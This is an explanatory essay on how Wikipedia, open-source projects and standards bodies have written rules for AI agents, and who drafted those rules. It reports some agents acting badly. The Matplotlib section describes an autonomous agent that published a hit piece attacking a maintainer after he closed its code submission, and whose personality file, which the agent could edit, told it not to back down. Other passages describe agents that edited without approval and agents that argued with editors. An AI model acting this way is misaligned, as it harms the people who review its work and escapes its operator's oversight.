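According to Beutler Ink, TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the rule, though people are likely to remember it as the reason. The dates support this account, since the thread on agents and the older guideline both predate the case. The case may still have persuaded some undecided editors.

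Editors needed very little from operators to write the rule. Editors could see the machine-written text on their own pages, and they knew how long it took to clean up. Because the ban applies to any text from a language model, nobody had to find out how a given agent worked or how often it went wrong.

A rule like this has the disadvantage of treating careful agents the same as careless ones. An operator who could show that his agent made fewer mistakes than the average editor would gain nothing. If Wikipedia ever wants to make an exception for such agents, it will need evidence from the people who run them.

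### Comments by machines, and what came later

Wikipedia also restricts what agents may add to its discussions. The English edition prohibits generative AI on talk pages, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains people to edit Wikipedia. Editors may hide AI-generated comments. They may also close a formal discussion early if it is irrelevant or disruptive, under a rule quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*.

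This rule silences the agent but not its operator, who can still argue for it in his own words. Editors could have hidden TomWikiAssist's complaint, for example, as machine-written without considering whether it was justified. If Jacobs had written it himself, somebody would have had to consider whether it was acceptable to ask for his LinkedIn account. He would also have had to answer the obvious question of why he had let the agent loose.

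An operator who rewrites his agent's comments to escape notice still has to read them and post them under his own account, which limits how many discussions he can join.

Wikipedia does not seem to have adopted a separate rule for agents since March. Three general rules already restrict them tightly: an agent needs approval as a bot, it may not write article text, and it may not speak for itself in discussions. In September 2026, Wikipedia added two software checks. One looks for citations that may have come from an AI, and the other warns people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot. The second is better suited to careless people than to agents, which don't need to paste anything.

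None of this does much about operators who never ask for approval. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) covers the Wikimedia Foundation's findings, which linked a group of agents to OpenAI. Those agents had not gone through bot approval either.

In June, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because nobody could trust it enough (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Neither Wales nor the foundation sets the rules. A foundation spokesperson told reporters that editorial policy belongs to the volunteers.

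But at least one volunteer, Tilman Bayer, has tried something similar. He used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to look for mistakes in Wikipedia's daily featured article, and over a month it flagged 56 possible ones. This sort of use needs no new rule, because a person reads each suggestion and decides whether to change the article.

### A known editor with a bot, a stranger with an agent

| | Operator of an approved bot | Jacobs |
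|---|---|---|
| Before the software ran | Filed a request and showed that editors wanted the task | Filed nothing |
| What it was to do | One task, described in advance | Write about whatever the agent found interesting |
| Who checked the first edits | The operator, and anyone who followed the trial | Volunteers who happened to look |
| Who answered questions | The operator | The agent |
| What the operator could lose | The bot's approval and a reputation among fellow editors | One account |

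The two kinds of operator in the table differ in their standing on Wikipedia and in what their software does. Standing matters to some extent, since a new editor's request is more likely to get a quick refusal, but a stranger with a link-repair bot could edit by hand for a few months, become known and apply again. What the software does also matters, because even a member of the Bot Approvals Group would have a hard time getting Jacobs's agent through her own group's process.

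The trial is the main obstacle. If a link-repair bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below about 6%. That still allows nearly 600 mistakes in the next 10,000 edits, but those edits will be of the same kind, and a longer trial can narrow the range. Fifty good edits about forecasting are much weaker evidence of what an agent will do when it moves on to medicine. An update to the agent's model could also make the trial results useless, even if its operator changed nothing.

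An operator's standing in the community does help after a mistake, because an established editor answers messages, repairs the damage and has years of goodwill to lose. That might be enough to justify a trial for an agent with a narrower job, such as suggesting sources for a person to check. But if an agent can do almost anything, its operator may be no better than anyone else at predicting its mistakes.

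If Wikipedia starts approving agents, the group will need members who understand them. Years of writing scripts only partly prepare someone for this, and many people with the right experience run agents for a living or work for companies that sell them. The lack of a rule on members' own requests has perhaps done little harm among hobbyists with link-repair bots, but it would matter much more if a request came from a member's employer.

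## Open-source projects whose contributors run or sell coding agents

Jacobs was a newcomer to Wikipedia, but in a large software project, the person with a stake in AI agents may be a longtime maintainer and may write the first draft of the rule. For example, the Linux kernel's guidance on AI tools came from a developer who works for Nvidia and had been using language models in his kernel work.

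### Who writes the rule and who accepts it

Someone who wants a rule enough to write it posts a draft to a mailing list or forum, or submits it as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to the code. Other contributors then suggest edits, often line by line.

Projects differ in who gives the rules final approval. Councils decided at Fedora and Gentoo, two versions of the Linux operating system, and at LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. In the kernel, the core that all versions of Linux share, the documentation maintainer accepted the text after checking that nobody objected.

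Writing a ban takes little knowledge of agents, as at Wikipedia, and Gentoo's is two sentences long. A rule that allows some uses has to specify what counts as use and what contributors must disclose. People who have worked with the tools are better at working out these details, and they would also lose the most from a ban. Their employers may have a view too, since Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that companies are pushing developers to use such tools.

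### The Linux kernel

Sasha Levin helps maintain the older Linux kernel versions that receive fixes for years after their release. In June 2025 he gave a talk, *AI for Kernel Engineers* (Levin, 2025). According to the programme, he worked at Nvidia and the talk would include examples of AI helping to analyse patches (proposed changes) for those versions. Corbet (2025) covered the talk for LWN, a Linux news site, in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*. Levin had also used a model to write a patch, which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it.

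Nvidia makes chips that run AI models, but its sales hardly depend on whether kernel patches are labeled. Levin's personal stake was more direct, because a ban would have stopped him from working in a way he had just publicly recommended.

That summer Levin proposed settings files for coding assistants, with guidelines for using them. A patch would credit the AI tool under an existing tag, "Co-developed-by". Only a person could add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Levin argued that the kernel project already accepted agents' patches on the same terms as anyone else's, and that the open question was what more to require.

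Several maintainers wanted to decide first whether to accept patches written with AI tools at all. Vlastimil Babka called the proposal "premature" because merging it would suggest that the kernel now officially welcomed AI-written code. In the discussion of Levin's *Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (2025), Lorenzo Stoakes wanted a written policy stating clearly that maintainers could refuse these patches. David Hildenbrand feared that contributors who couldn't explain their own patches would feed his questions back into the tool. Kees Cook, who found the tools useful, thought nobody could enforce a ban. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the rule said, so he wanted to encourage them to be open about it.

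Senior kernel maintainers discussed a policy for machine-learning tools at their annual summit in December 2025. Levin opened the session by listing what people already agreed on, according to the start of LWN's report, which Lifeboat Foundation reproduces in *Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development*.

1. A person is accountable for every patch, even if a model helped to write it.
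2. Patches made purely by machine, with no human involvement, are not welcome.
3. Maintainers may accept or reject machine-generated patches as they see fit.
4. Contributors should disclose their use of tools in some way.

Levin then wrote the rule in a *README* patch, which he posted that month and soon revised. Under the patch, agents may not add Signed-off-by, the human submitter is responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, and an "Assisted-by" tag should name the tool and model version. The text covers the first and fourth points but does not state the second or third.

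The omission may be harmless, because a submitter who must review all the code can't send purely machine-made patches, and kernel maintainers have always been able to turn patches down. But Stoakes had specifically asked for the third point in writing, and a written rule would make it easier for a maintainer to refuse every AI-assisted patch.

Levin did accept other criticisms. He replaced the "Co-developed-by" tag with "Assisted-by", which Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested as a better choice. His revised draft also stated the submitter's duty to review the code, which the first draft had left implicit.

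Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, asked for only one change: moving most of the text out of the README, a file meant for humans. He wrote that he would apply the new version if nobody screamed, and a few weeks later reported that nobody had. Silence over the Christmas holidays is weak evidence of agreement, though kernel developers had been arguing about the subject for months. The guidance shipped with Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin had promised to write something down but had not committed to enforcing it.

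The requirement to name AI tools was soon disputed again. In 2025 Jakub Kicinski had objected that naming them in the permanent record of changes was "just free advertising". In July 2026 Christian Brauner made the same complaint and proposed replacing the names with "LLM". Corbet wrote in *coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026) that he was nervous about applying the change because he didn't think it was his role to set such policy. He also said that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out. According to an exchange in *coding-assistants* (Pinchart, 2026), Brauner would have preferred to drop the kernel-wide requirement and let each part of the project set its own.

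Cook had pointed out that the tool names would help maintainers find every patch from a particular tool if they ever needed to, and Steven Rostedt thought the names could reveal patterns in a tool's bugs. Removing them would give vendors less publicity, but maintainers would lose some information.

Brauner's patch names his employer, Amutable, in brackets after his own name, and two reviewers listed Arm in the same way. Levin could have done this too, but his patch gives only a kernel.org address. It also doesn't mention his own use of AI. Many of his colleagues must have known about that from his talk, but a newcomer reading the patch would not.

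DeVault (2026) reports in a critical essay, *AI in Linux*, that just over 1,200 kernel changes carried an Assisted-by tag by late July 2026. Some of those tags may refer to older kinds of tool, but the count also misses AI-assisted patches whose authors did not disclose the AI use or whose maintainers removed the tag.

### Fedora and LLVM

Fedora's main sponsor is Red Hat, which IBM owns, and both companies sell AI products. Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal* describes the draft as an attempt to bring together the views contributors gave in a survey in the summer of 2024. Respondents had expressed both hopes for AI and worries about privacy, ethics and quality.

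The first draft still encouraged AI use rather than just permitting it. In the comment *How to check copyright?*, LWN editor jzb (2025) quotes a sentence from the draft that begins "We encourage the use of AI assistants". In the same LWN discussion (2025), a reader argued that the community shouldn't have to solve problems in products "pushed by wealthy corporations", and brought up IBM's purchase of Red Hat.

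A second draft was more neutral and stressed the contributor's responsibility. The final policy, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), allows AI assistance and makes contributors fully accountable for what they submit. LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) reports substantial changes from the initial proposal, including a new requirement to disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool.

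Fedora gave people two weeks to comment before its council voted, though the discussion went on for longer. Under Fedora's voting instructions, a council member who opposed the text had to explain why at the next meeting, and everyone would then look for a version they could all accept. This gives a lone dissenter more power than a majority vote would, although some people will find it easier to agree than to explain an objection at a meeting. The council approved the policy on 22 October 2025. It expected to update the policy as the technology changed, according to the announcement reposted by un1xn3ws (2025).

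The policy lists Jason Brooks, the Fedora Council and the Fedora community as its authors, but it doesn't name Brooks's employer. When a project has a corporate sponsor, readers could reasonably want to know whether the drafter works for it.

Reid Kleckner, an LLVM maintainer, borrowed heavily from Fedora's policy for his first draft of LLVM's, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*. The draft also limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. After several meetings and a long forum discussion, he removed most of the Fedora text. He thought its idea of "owning the contribution" was too vague, and wrote in LLVM's forum that contributors should instead have to review their work and be ready to answer questions about it.

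The final LLVM policy requires a "human in the loop". Contributors may use any tools they like, but they must read and review all generated code or text before asking anyone else to. The policy advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand. Kleckner's changes made the rule less strict about the size of contributions and clearer about review.

Pranav Kant, a participant in the policy review, had a plain interest in the outcome because he was proposing a bot that would use AI to fix LLVM's files for Bazel, a system for building software. In December 2025 he linked to the proposal in the review (Kant 2025, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*). Two days later he suggested that LLVM say explicitly that it would discuss exceptions, as QEMU, which had a much stricter rule, already did.

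Kant's suggestion would have helped his bot, but the link let everybody see why he might want it. He asked only for a way to apply in public, so the community would still have made the decision.

Some contributors wanted a stricter rule. One objector on LLVM's forum pointed out that the project had long discouraged automated or bulk changes, even those made with very simple scripts, and allowed them only with the community's approval. The objector saw no reason to treat AI-generated changes differently. On this view, a policy that let contributors use any tool would be looser than LLVM's tradition, whatever conditions it added.

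By mid-January, Kleckner was reluctant to edit his draft much further because the project council had responded well to it. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kleckner (2026) set aside one suggestion even though he suspected that LLVM would end up adopting it. The LLVM council accepted the policy because it found broad support and thought the proposal's backers had made enough effort to answer opposing views. This process, like the IETF's rough consensus, depends heavily on the judgment of whoever decides. If most council members worked for one firm that sold agents, their judgment would be less trustworthy, which is an argument for capping the number of seats any employer may hold.

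### Gentoo's ban

On 27 February 2024, Michał Górny, a member of Gentoo's elected council, proposed a ban on AI-generated contributions. Tux Machines' *Gentoo Linux tells AI-generated code contributions to fork off* (2024) gives his reasons as possible copyright infringement, poor quality, and ethical objections to AI's power consumption and to the role of large corporations.

The Gentoo Council discussed Górny's proposal in March and passed it on 14 April by six votes to none, according to It's FOSS's account of the vote. The Gentoo Council (2024) lists six people at that meeting, including Górny, so he must have voted for his own proposal. He announced in *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024) that the council had kept his original wording. The rule forbids any content created with the help of AI language tools, but the council can reconsider if someone makes the case for a tool without copyright,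 ethical or quality problems.

One objector on Gentoo's mailing list called the proposal "performative", arguing that people who meant to abuse language models would do so anyway and that developers already used common sense to filter out junk. Another participant had asked whether Gentoo would still allow translation tools such as DeepL. The answer would matter to contributors who struggle to write in English, and the wording Gentoo adopted seems to forbid such tools.

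Górny had strong opinions about AI but no obvious private stake in it, so by the standard of Wikipedia's guideline he was at most biased and had no conflict of interest. He drafted the rule and then helped decide on it. A maintainer who sold coding agents would have met with much more suspicion for doing the same, and fairly, because she would have had money at stake. But Gentoo's users were no better protected against a mistake in Górny's draft than they would have been against one in hers.

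### Did interested drafters write looser rules?

| Project | Drafter's stake | What changed before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Levin works for Nvidia and uses AI in kernel work | New tag for AI tools, clearer duty to review code |
| Fedora | Unclear for Brooks; the main sponsor's owner sells AI tools | Encouragement dropped, disclosure added |
| LLVM | Unclear for Kleckner | Line limit replaced by advice, review duty made explicit |
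| Gentoo | None evident for Górny, who opposed AI on principle | Nothing |

The only ban came from the drafter who opposed AI, while the drafter with the best-documented stake wrote a permissive rule. This is consistent with people who have a stake writing looser rules, but it is very weak evidence. Even if the other three drafters all had a stake and it made no difference, the one ban would still come from the drafter without a stake a quarter of the time by chance. Including Gentoo because it chose a ban would also fix the outcome of one of the four cases in advance.

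Other explanations are possible. Gentoo acted in early 2024, when coding tools were much weaker, while the other three adopted their rules between October 2025 and early 2026. People can also be enthusiastic about AI before they have any stake in it, so Levin might have written the same text if his job had nothing to do with AI.

Comparing drafts within one project removes some of these problems. While Levin was working on his proposal, David Alan Gilbert drafted a rule that would have required a "Generated-by" tag for both AI tools and older code-generating tools. Dave Hansen, who wrote from an Intel address, later drafted a more general guide, *Documentation* (Hansen), which said it contained no new rules and asked contributors to show their work. None of the three proposed a ban. Levin's rules were about as strict as Gilbert's on disclosure, and he also barred agents from signing off patches.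 If his stake made his draft looser, the effect was hard to see. The two missing points from the summit are the best evidence for such an effect, but they have an innocent explanation.

The cases do show that drafters who have a stake in AI or are enthusiastic about it do not always get everything they first propose. Fedora's contributors removed the encouragement from the draft and gained a disclosure rule. People who use AI may also ask for more safeguards. In August 2026, an editor of Bitcoin's improvement proposals, the documents in which developers suggest changes to Bitcoin, drafted an AI policy. A commenter used three chatbots to research it and disclosed this. *Add AI policy* (jonatack, 2026) records that the commenter wanted contributors to verify their work before submitting it, and later drafted instructions for agents not to publish anything on their own. The editor took some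 of the suggestions but closed the proposal in October without adopting it, partly because he sympathised with another participant who preferred simply to reject bad work.

Kleckner started from Fedora's policy and the Bitcoin editor started from one at a related project, so a drafter's influence can spread well beyond the project that debated the rule. Volunteers who borrow a rule may never see the objections to it. A study comparing many projects would have to treat copied rules as related cases, or it would count one influential draft as several independent decisions.

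### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib that was meant to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software as TomWikiAssist. Matplotlib already required new code to have a human in the loop "who can demonstrate understanding of the changes", according to a post by Shambaugh quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

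Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent had broken the general rule and taken a task he had written up for beginners. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh) that preparing the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. He wanted to help a new contributor learn, and an agent would not become a member of the project. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to use.

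The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. Those commenters had no say over Matplotlib's rule, but a maintainer who expects this sort of reaction may hesitate to enforce such a rule.

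Days later the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

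The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

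Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent. He based this partly on 59 hours of continuous activity and on differences in style between the agent's writing and the operator's. He was well informed, but these are one person's estimates, and no outsider could check the operator's account because the only independent logs covered the agent's public activity. The operator also had an obvious reason to play down any involvement.

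Even a truthful statement came too late to help Shambaugh, who had to decide on the submission without knowing who ran the agent or what instructions it had. He could decide because the rule required a person who understood the code, and none had appeared. He also asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still discussing.

The written rule has since become more explicit. In an undated and apparently older copy of its *Contributing guide*, Matplotlib told people not to post AI output as comments and to make sure they understood any code AI had helped write, but did not mention agents. By 23 February 2026, the guide banned posting AI-generated content through bots or agents, according to Golin (2026). The project may have added that ban before the attack or because of it. In the current guide, Matplotlib bars agents from interacting directly with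 the project and asks contributors to disclose their use of AI, but still allows people to use AI to understand the code, look for ideas or translate their comments.

Matteo Golin proposed that NuttX, another open-source project, adopt Matplotlib's rule almost word for word. Another participant asked him to soften the ban on automated posting, since having an agent submit human-written code seemed a natural next step. Golin refused because he thought a submission with no human in the loop was "slop", though he did not object to people using AI to improve their English. Neither appears to have been selling anything, and they disagreed about the same point that operators and maintainers disagree about elsewhere.

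### GitHub's two roles

Matplotlib, LLVM and Bitcoin's proposals take contributions through GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. GitHub also sells Copilot, which includes an agent that can write code and open pull requests, so it earns money from agents while deciding which controls maintainers have over them. It can influence a project's rules without a vote or council seat, because maintainers can't turn on a control that GitHub hasn't built. The Linux kernel depends on GitHub much less, since its developers send patches by email.

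Early in 2026 GitHub acknowledged that the volume of poor contributions was a serious problem for maintainers. In February it added two settings that let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from people they have added as collaborators.

Either setting will keep out a stranger's agent, but it will also keep out every human newcomer. That suits a project that doesn't want outside code. It would be a poor choice for Matplotlib, which writes up easy tasks to attract new contributors. Such a project needs a way to refuse agents while staying open to people, which neither setting provides.

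GitHub's commercial interest could explain this gap, since a simple way to refuse agents would make Copilot's agents less useful. The gap could also exist because agents are hard to filter. An agent can work through an ordinary account, as Rathbun did, and a filter that relied on operators to label their agents would mostly catch those with honest operators. GitHub also has a good reason to keep maintainers happy, because coding agents are less useful if the projects people want to improve refuse their contributions. Without evidence about how the company chose these controls, it would be unfair to call the result capture.

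GitHub's treatment of its own product is a better test. GitHub knows which pull requests come from Copilot's agent, so it could let maintainers refuse those without having to identify pull requests from other agents, which is harder. Matplotlib's maintainers can close an agent's submission themselves and ban its account from the project, but their guide also warns that they may report people to GitHub. If such a report involves Copilot's agent, GitHub will have to handle a complaint about a product it sells.

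## Standards bodies where agent makers hold the seats

GitHub decides which controls the projects on its site can have. The people who write technical standards can largely decide this for most of the web, including small wikis whose members have never heard of the committees involved. Companies that make or run agents do much of the writing. They hold most of the board seats at the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts several of the main standards for agents. The IETF has no such seats, and the companies argue there with publishers, browser makers and campaigners.

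### How a standard becomes a rule

Most internet standards are voluntary. They start to work as rules once enough software follows them, because a site can then easily refuse only what that software lets it refuse.

An example is robots.txt, a small text file in which a site lists the crawlers (programs that fetch pages in bulk) that may visit its pages. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) points out that the format has a line for the crawler's name but none for what its owner will do with the pages. A site can ask OpenAI not to train its main models on the site's pages by blocking GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses for that purpose. If a company used one crawler for both search and training, the site would have to accept both or refuse both.

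The format also puts the work on site owners. A crawler may fetch everything unless the site's owner objects, so each owner has to keep track of new crawlers and add them to the file. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, by contrast, the operator must ask first. If a million site owners each spend ten minutes a year on the file, together they spend about 167,000 hours. But as Olson's logic would predict, no single owner loses enough to spend a week arguing at a standards meeting.

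Governments can also give a standard more force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey robots.txt as the IETF specifies it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. Keller (2026) reports in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that some IETF participants saw this as an attempt to spread European rules worldwide through a technical committee. He thinks they misread the code, but their suspicion made agreement harder.

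### What a seat costs at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, with one project from each of three companies. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that give coding agents instructions for working on a software project. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a framework for building agents. By then, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), people had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents. More than 60,000 projects and agent frameworks had adopted AGENTS.md, according to the same source.

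Both standards affect rules that volunteers write. A maintainer could use AGENTS.md to tell agents not to open pull requests. Having one agreed place for such an instruction helps, though the model still has to read and follow it.

Many older services require developers to register an application before it can connect. MCP lets agents and servers connect without any prior relationship, which removes the trust that came from registering in advance, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). MCP's maintainers are working on substitutes, which may work well. But registering in advance is roughly what Wikipedia asks of bots, and a wiki that set up an MCP server would depend on engineers elsewhere for a convenient way to keep requiring registration.

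Organisations join the Agentic AI Foundation at one of four levels. The table shows the prices the foundation listed in October 2026 for organisations that do not already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Price | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $370,000, with a limit of eight members and no places left | One guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $220,000 | May nominate someone for a shared, elected seat |
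| Silver | $10,000 to $95,000, depending on number of employees | None listed |
| Associate | Free to approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies | None, and no vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation had eight platinum members at launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2026 the foundation's *Members* page listed among their benefits "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Each company has only one seat, so a cap on seats per employer would change little.

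Platinum members also fill the technical committee. Each has one representative on it, according to Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, and anyone may watch its meetings. The foundation also has seven working groups. The one on identity and trust is studying how to keep a human in the loop when agents act on their own, an issue Matplotlib's maintainers and Wikipedia's editors have been arguing about. Members at every level may join the groups, but in February all the groups' chairs came from platinum and gold members.

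### What maintainers decide

Paying the platinum fee doesn't directly give a company a say over the text of MCP. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally", and that project maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions. The foundation also holds the trademarks, so a company that donated a project can't simply take the name back.

This arrangement is common at the Linux Foundation. OpenAI describes the Agentic AI Foundation as a "directed fund", a pot of money with its own board. LF Edge (2021), the charter of another such fund, gives the board control of the money and leaves each project's governance to that project's charter.

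The same people can appear on both sides of this division. Nick Cooper represents OpenAI on the board and is also a core maintainer of MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. Paul Carleton, another core maintainer, works for Anthropic. Both may have earned the role through good work, and people who build models are obvious candidates to maintain a protocol for connecting them. But if most of the maintainers work for platinum members, leaving decisions to maintainers doesn't take those decisions away from the companies. Counting the maintainers by employer would be a simple way to find out how much the separation limits the companies' control.

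The Linux Foundation's assurance is also about control by one company. It offers less protection against something all eight companies want, such as easy access to websites for their agents. The eight don't agree on everything, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and Bloomberg publishes news that other companies' agents might summarise. A wiki could learn more from their disputes than from their agreement that every site should have an MCP server.

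The fee probably matters most when the foundation chooses projects. By October 2026 it hosted ten. One of the newest, Open Responses, came from OpenAI and draws on its developer interface, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). OpenAI holds one of the eight seats on the committee that reviews proposed projects.

### Neutral between whom?

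The Agentic AI Foundation describes itself as neutral and as advancing the public interest. To its members, neutrality mainly means that no vendor can use a shared standard against the others. The foundation has had some success with this kind of neutrality. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, launched a joint extension to MCP that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. A wiki needs a different kind, between the companies that make agents and the sites the agents visit.

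Alek Tarkowski made a similar point two days after the launch in *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), published by Open Future, a think tank that works on the digital commons. He argued that although MCP is open, an AI company designed it and expects the owners of data and content to adopt it, so its openness mostly helps agents move around more easily. He wanted the Wikimedia movement to represent the commons, partly because AI developers depend on Wikipedia. One issue it could raise was how agents should credit their sources.

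Tarkowski makes a good case that Wikimedia has a stake. A seat might not achieve much, because one vote among nine or so would seldom decide anything, but a board member could still see proposals early and make companies answer objections in front of their competitors. The Wikimedia Foundation could not make commitments on behalf of Wikipedia's volunteers, who set their own editorial policy. The platinum seats are all taken, but the Foundation could pay for gold membership and stand for the shared seat, or join free as an associate and take part in working groups without a vote.

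Few volunteer communities seem to have tried either. In February 2026 all 146 members of the Agentic AI Foundation were in the paying tiers. In May the foundation named 12 new associates, including Consumer Reports, the US Army and the Rust Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). In August it added 21 more, among them the physics laboratory CERN and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Neither announcement mentions Wikimedia. The Rust Foundation probably comes closest to a volunteer community, but it is a nonprofit that supports the people who maintain the Rust programming language, and it has corporate backers.

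By 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members. About a sixth of them, the 51 associates admitted in three rounds, have no vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a gold member that month, which shows that a nonprofit can get closer to the board if it can afford the fee.

### What a site may refuse

The IETF's working groups do much of their business on mailing lists, which are free to take part in. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) describes a workshop that a related body held in September 2024 on practical ways to opt out of AI uses. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025.

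The IETF group has to define which uses of content a site can object to and specify how the site attaches its objections to its pages, for instance in robots.txt. The group's *AI Preferences* page lists enforcement and auditing as out of scope. A company could therefore ignore the objections, and the site would need a technical block or a law to stop it.

The first draft of the definitions came from Open Future, which is neither a publisher nor an AI company. Open Future published a vocabulary in March 2025, and the group adopted it as a starting point in May. Keller, who wrote Open Future's brief on the group, also edits the draft and discloses this in a footnote. The draft contained a broad category covering most automated analysis of text and data. Some participants thought this category would restrict too many legitimate uses, while others wanted it because generative AI had arrived before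 anyone could object.

Publishers wanted to refuse other AI uses of their pages as well as training. A trained model can still fetch a page and summarise it, and people who read the summary may not visit the site. AI developers opposed a category for such uses. Some public-interest participants were also uneasy, because the category could give site owners more control over public pages than copyright law does.

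A related dispute concerned search. According to Keller, publishers couldn't refuse the dominant search engine's AI summaries without dropping out of its results. Publishers asked for a category that would keep them in search but out of AI. Companies that both develop models and run search engines answered that ordinary search now depends so heavily on AI that they couldn't provide it to a site that refused AI uses. This may be true, but publishers can't easily check it because only the companies can see how their search engines work.

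After meetings in Zurich and Montreal ended without agreement, the chairs removed the most disputed categories, including the broad one. Open Future's position as first drafter did not keep the broad category in. At the end of 2025 only two categories remained, one for training foundation models and one for something like traditional search. An IETF meeting summary describes the chairs' approach as a "minimum viable product".

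The draft has grown a little since then. Version 07 is dated 19 August 2026 (Thomson, 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*), and 日高 reports that version 08, out by mid-September, had three categories. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Alissa Cooper, 2026) reports that by early November the group had nearly settled what counts as training and, after a more heated argument, had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It was still divided over what deployed models do with pages. It had missed its original deadline of August 2025 and a later one in August 2026.

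### Four companies choose their own signal

In the last week of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a signal that the working group had not yet considered. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, proposes that a site put a name for a purpose, such as AI training, in the robots.txt line that normally names a crawler. A few lines would then replace a growing list of separate entries.

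Cooper says that the working group's own draft contains a similar mechanism, but that many crawlers already in use could read Kelley's version sooner. People who run crawlers are well placed to notice practical advantages like this, which is a good reason to involve them.

Kelley's proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft like it, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. But all four companies have promised to support the signal by 2027, and Cooper thinks it could become the usual way to refuse training, regardless of what the IETF decides. She notes that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the working group, while OpenAI has contributed very little. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says the company's existing controls will stay in place.

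The four companies also chose which use would be easy to refuse. The signal covers training and has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft run nearly all of web search and the companies could have borrowed the group's definition. Cooper thinks a simple way to accept search and refuse training would have been powerful. The companies may have wanted to avoid that choice, or they may have started with training because the group was closest to agreeing on it.

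Some of the burden falls on sites that had already refused AI uses of their content. Microsoft has treated two older labels, NoArchive and NoCache, as a way to opt out. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites relying on these labels will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. If a wiki's administrator added one of the labels years ago and has since left, the wiki's pages may become available for training again without anyone there noticing. *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (TheDropTimes, 2026) reports that sites running on Drupal, a free publishing system, would also have to build some of the support themselves.

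The signal won't mean quite the same thing everywhere, either. Rijo reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, in which Gemini looks up material to support an answer. A site owner who objects to training but welcomes grounding may not be able to tell Google so with the signal.

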